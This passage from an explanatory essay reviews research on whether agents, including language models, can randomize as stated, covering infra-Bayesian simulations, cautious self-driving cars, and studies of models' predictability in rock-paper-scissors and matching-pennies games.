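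The agent knew the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy from the start, and its designers acknowledge that it had nothing to learn. The test therefore shows that the agent can plan against a predictor it understands. None of the reported tests used a predictor that penalizes randomizing.

In another test, a mechanism that may be hostile sets new odds every round. Action 1 gives a reward of 1 with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and action 2 does so with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. The agent always takes action 2, which guarantees an average of at least 0.4. It would do so even if action 1 had given better results so far, because the mechanism could lower action 1's odds once the agent switched to it. A Bayesian agent that considers all the permitted odds equally likely would also take action 2, so this behaviour doesn't require the new theory.

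A third test does involve learning. One action succeeds 70% of the time and the other 30%, but in a "risky" world the better-looking action occasionally causes a catastrophe, a loss of 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent judges each action by the worse of the two cases, without assigning a probability to the world being risky. When 99% of worlds were risky, it suffered a catastrophe in 4% of runs, compared with 65% for a Bayesian agent that wrongly assumed only 1% were risky.

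A Bayesian agent with correct beliefs also had a 4% catastrophe rate if it was greedy, meaning that it always took the action it rated highest. With Thompson sampling, which explores more, its catastrophe rate was 7.5% and its median regret was three times as high, although its worst runs were no worse. When 99% of worlds were safe, the infra-Bayesian agent's caution led to a median regret of 39.6, compared with 0.4 for the greedy Bayesian agent with correct beliefs.

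### Drivers and cautious cars

Bell and colleagues use self-driving cars to explain how an experiment with random actions can mislead a designer. Suppose a car decides at random each morning whether to drive carefully or aggressively. Other drivers don't know which it has chosen, so they treat it the same either way. The data might show that careful driving prevents many accidents and makes journeys only slightly longer. But if the company then makes all its cars careful, drivers learn that these cars give way and start cutting in front of them. Journeys become much longer than the experiment suggested, and some of the safety benefit disappears.

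The reports of bullying that Bell and colleagues cite offer some evidence for this last step, although the earlier one, a 2016 magazine article, has a headline in the future tense, "Humans will bully mild-mannered autonomous cars." Passengers in *A User-driven Design Framework for Robotaxi* (2026) similarly said that driverless taxis were too cautious, so other drivers could cut them off, and one remarked that drivers in Wuhan won't necessarily yield.

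These are passengers' impressions, not measurements of how other drivers behave. They suggest that people take advantage of a car's known habits, but some drivers may just be reacting to a car that is already slowing down. The impressions also provide no evidence about randomizing, because nobody varied how often the cars drove assertively. An occasional assertive manoeuvre might deter drivers from cutting in, or it might make no difference because drivers would still expect the next car to give way.

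A company could test this by giving its cars a different share of assertive trips in each city and telling local drivers that share. Neither these reports nor the simulations above include a case where a deployed learner lost reward because a system modeling it detected its exploration.

### Can a language model follow stated odds?

An agent built from a language model won't necessarily explore as often as its designer tells it to. The model writes one token at a time, usually a word or part of a word, and normally draws each token at random from a set of probabilities, which become more even at a higher temperature. But these random draws don't ensure that the model makes a choice with the probability it was given.

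In *Failure to Mix*, Yang and Zhang (2025) asked eight models to answer "1" with a stated probability and "0" otherwise, and sent each request 100 separate times. When the stated probability of "1" was 49%, the models answered "0" nearly every time. Raising the temperature of one model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, to its maximum had almost no effect. The models acted like a most-likely-act predictor, giving the more probable answer instead of following the odds.

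Newer models have the same problem. In *Do Language Models Mix?*, Foster (2026) asked six models to choose between two options with stated probabilities from 1% to 99%. When the probabilities were unequal, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash always chose the likelier option after reasoning step by step. GPT-6 Luna chose the less likely one in 6 of 960 replies. Foster ran three smaller models both with and without reasoning. For one of them, Qwen3.8, reasoning raised the average error from 9.1 to 18.4 percentage points.

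So if a designer told one of these models to explore in 10% of rounds, it would hardly explore at all. A predictor that sampled the model would probably conclude that the model was deterministic. But at any temperature above zero, every token keeps a positive probability unless the software cuts off the unlikely ones. A predictor that could read those probabilities and punished any randomness would still leave box 2 empty. The model would then lose the prize without learning anything from exploration.

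In *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players*, Zhao, Du and Wang (2026) asked 11 models for random numbers from 15 probability distributions, such as the bell curve. When they requested 1,000 numbers per distribution one at a time, ten models failed every statistical test and the other passed one. The models did slightly better when they wrote all 1,000 numbers in a single reply, and the best model passed 40% of the tests.

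Zhao and colleagues also asked models to write medical quiz questions with the correct answer equally likely to be A, B, C or D. One model made C correct 54.6% of the time and A only 4.5%. A student who knew this could get more than half the answers right by always choosing C.

The failures also depend on the task. *Evaluating Stochastic Collapse and Implicit Bias in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) found that several models' coin tosses were nearly fair in one language but strongly favoured one side in another. When choosing numbers between −10 and 10, most models favoured certain ones, especially ±3 and ±7, yet most produced four-digit PINs that were close to uniform.

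### Sequences that are too even

A model that can see its earlier choices may pick each option in the right overall proportion and still be predictable. In one of Foster's tests, each model made ten choices in a row between two equally likely options, with a record of its previous choices. Five of the six models switched options between 80% and 99% of the time. All 48 of Gemma 4's sequences contained exactly five of each option, whereas a fair coin would produce about 12 such sequences out of 48. An opponent who knew this could work out the last choice by counting the first nine.

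West and Potts (2025), in *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, found a similar pattern when they asked language models for ten random numbers from 0 to 10. A truly random list usually contains several repeats, most often three. Lists from a base model, which has learned only to continue text, also most often had three, but lists from versions of it further trained to follow instructions most often had none. An opponent who saw a few of a trained version's numbers could rule them out for the rest of the list.

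People have the same habit of avoiding repeats, as West and Potts point out, and also tend to pick 7 when asked for a random number. But people and models seem to differ when the odds are unequal. According to Foster, people tend to choose each option roughly in proportion to its probability, while the models nearly always choose the more likely one.

### Playing against an opponent that predicts

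West and Potts also had versions of Llama 3.1 play rock-paper-scissors against a program that could read the model's probabilities for its next move. The program played whatever beat the most likely move, which makes it a hostile most-likely-act predictor. Each model played 500 games of ten rounds.

They also tested hide-and-seek, in which the program searched the model's likeliest hiding place. The scores are the percentage of rounds the model won minus the percentage it lost:

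| Player | Rock-paper-scissors | Hide-and-seek |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller base model | −21.6 | 33.8 |
| Smaller model with Meta's instruction training | −36.9 | −13.0 |
| Larger base model | −15.0 | 51.0 |
| Larger model with Meta's instruction training | −50.1 | −38.0 |
| Uniformly random player | 0 | 71.4 |

The larger model with Meta's training lost 67% of its rounds of rock-paper-scissors, twice as many as a random player would. The models with further training also became more predictable after a win or a draw than after a loss. The type of training mattered, since a larger model trained only on example answers scored −21.3, only slightly worse than the base model. These models date from 2024, and the program could see their probabilities, which an ordinary opponent could not.

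Misaki and Akiba (2025) tested a defence against opponents that see only past moves in *String Seed of Thought*. They prompted a language model to write a random-looking string of characters and calculate its choice from that string. For example, the model may add up the characters' numerical codes, divide by three and play rock, paper or scissors according to the remainder. A bias towards rock then matters much less, because the model writes the string before working out which move it produces.

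In one experiment, a model played 100 games against each of ten strong rock-paper-scissors programs that look for patterns. The programs had access to the full history of the match, and the model had access to none of it. With the string method, the model's average score was close to zero. It scored lower when told to play the equilibrium strategy without a string, and lost consistently when told only to try to win. A perfectly random player's score over 100 games typically varies by about eight points either way, so one match is weak evidence, but a random player would also average close to zero over ten matches.

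The method also made choices match stated odds more closely. When told to choose heads 30% of the time and tails 70%, DeepSeek-R1 missed the target by 26 percentage points on average without the string and by 4.3 with it. An ordinary random-number generator missed by 4.0 over the same number of draws.

The method can fail if the strings have a pattern. Of 1,000 strings that QwQ-32B wrote, 947 began with a 7. In 50 of its replies, the model used only the first character to choose between heads and tails, and 45 of those strings began with a 7. It chose tails in 43 of the 45. The method also does not protect against an opponent that can read the string before moving, or that can rerun the model with the same random draws.

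### Knowing the right odds and not using them

Yang and Zhang found that language models could work out the right mixture in a matching-pennies game but didn't choose in those proportions. When they described a similar game as a startup competing with a dominant company, Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the smaller prize instead of randomizing, reasoning that its rival would expect it to go for the biggest one. A rival that followed the same reasoning one step further would beat it.

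Foster used another version of matching pennies to find out what models respond to. In one setting the payoffs in dollars were as follows, with the row player's first:

| | Column plays left | Column plays right |
|---|---|---|
| Row plays top | 80, 10 | 10, 20 |
| Row plays bottom | 10, 20 | 20, 10 |

In equilibrium, the row player plays top half the time, no matter how much the $80 prize is raised, because this keeps the column player indifferent. The column player plays left one time in eight. But when the models played as the row player and reasoned first, they chose top in 95% to 99.7% of replies. In a 2001 experiment by Goeree and Holt with the same payoff ratio, 96% of people chose top.

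Suppose a model plays top 97% of the time and its opponent knows this. The opponent plays right and averages $19.70, compared with $15 in equilibrium. The model averages $10.30 instead of $18.75.

With a $20 prize in place of the $80 one, the row player's options were equally attractive, and the models nearly always chose whichever option Foster had listed first. He had listed each option first half the time, so the models appeared to split their choices evenly. An opponent who saw the same wording could have predicted almost every choice.

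Foster read a sample of the models' reasoning. In all 48 replies he read from Gemma 4, from Qwen3.8, and from Haiku as the column player, the model calculated the equilibrium odds and then argued for a single action. In one reply, the model wrote that it would be flipping a coin in equilibrium, added "But since I have to pick one", and chose top.

Access to a random-number tool fixed this problem for only some models. When Foster gave them the odds as well as the tool, all six followed the odds closely, with average errors of 0.9 to 3 percentage points. In the game, where they had to decide for themselves whether to randomize, Haiku used the tool in nearly every decision. Gemma 4 used it 98% of the time when its options were equally attractive, but only 7% of the time when one prize was larger. This pattern makes an agent easiest to predict when the most money is at stake.

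To estimate how much an opponent could gain, Foster used half of each model's replies to choose the best response and the other half to score it. Even with the tool available, the opponent would have earned about 4% to 14% more than its equilibrium payoff against four of the six models. The gains against Haiku and Luna were too small to distinguish from zero. Foster calculated these gains from recorded replies, so they don't show whether a live opponent would find the weakness. An opponent that did find it might be able to use what it learned from one agent against others built on the same model.

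People are not reliably better at this. In laboratory games that Foster cites, the overall share of each choice is often close to equilibrium, but individual players depart from it. Professional tennis players and penalty takers, who have high stakes and a lot of practice, come closer to equilibrium. In another experiment he cites, 29% of people paid a small fee at least once to let a simulated coin choose between two lotteries. They had no opponent, so this doesn't show that people would pay to be unpredictable.
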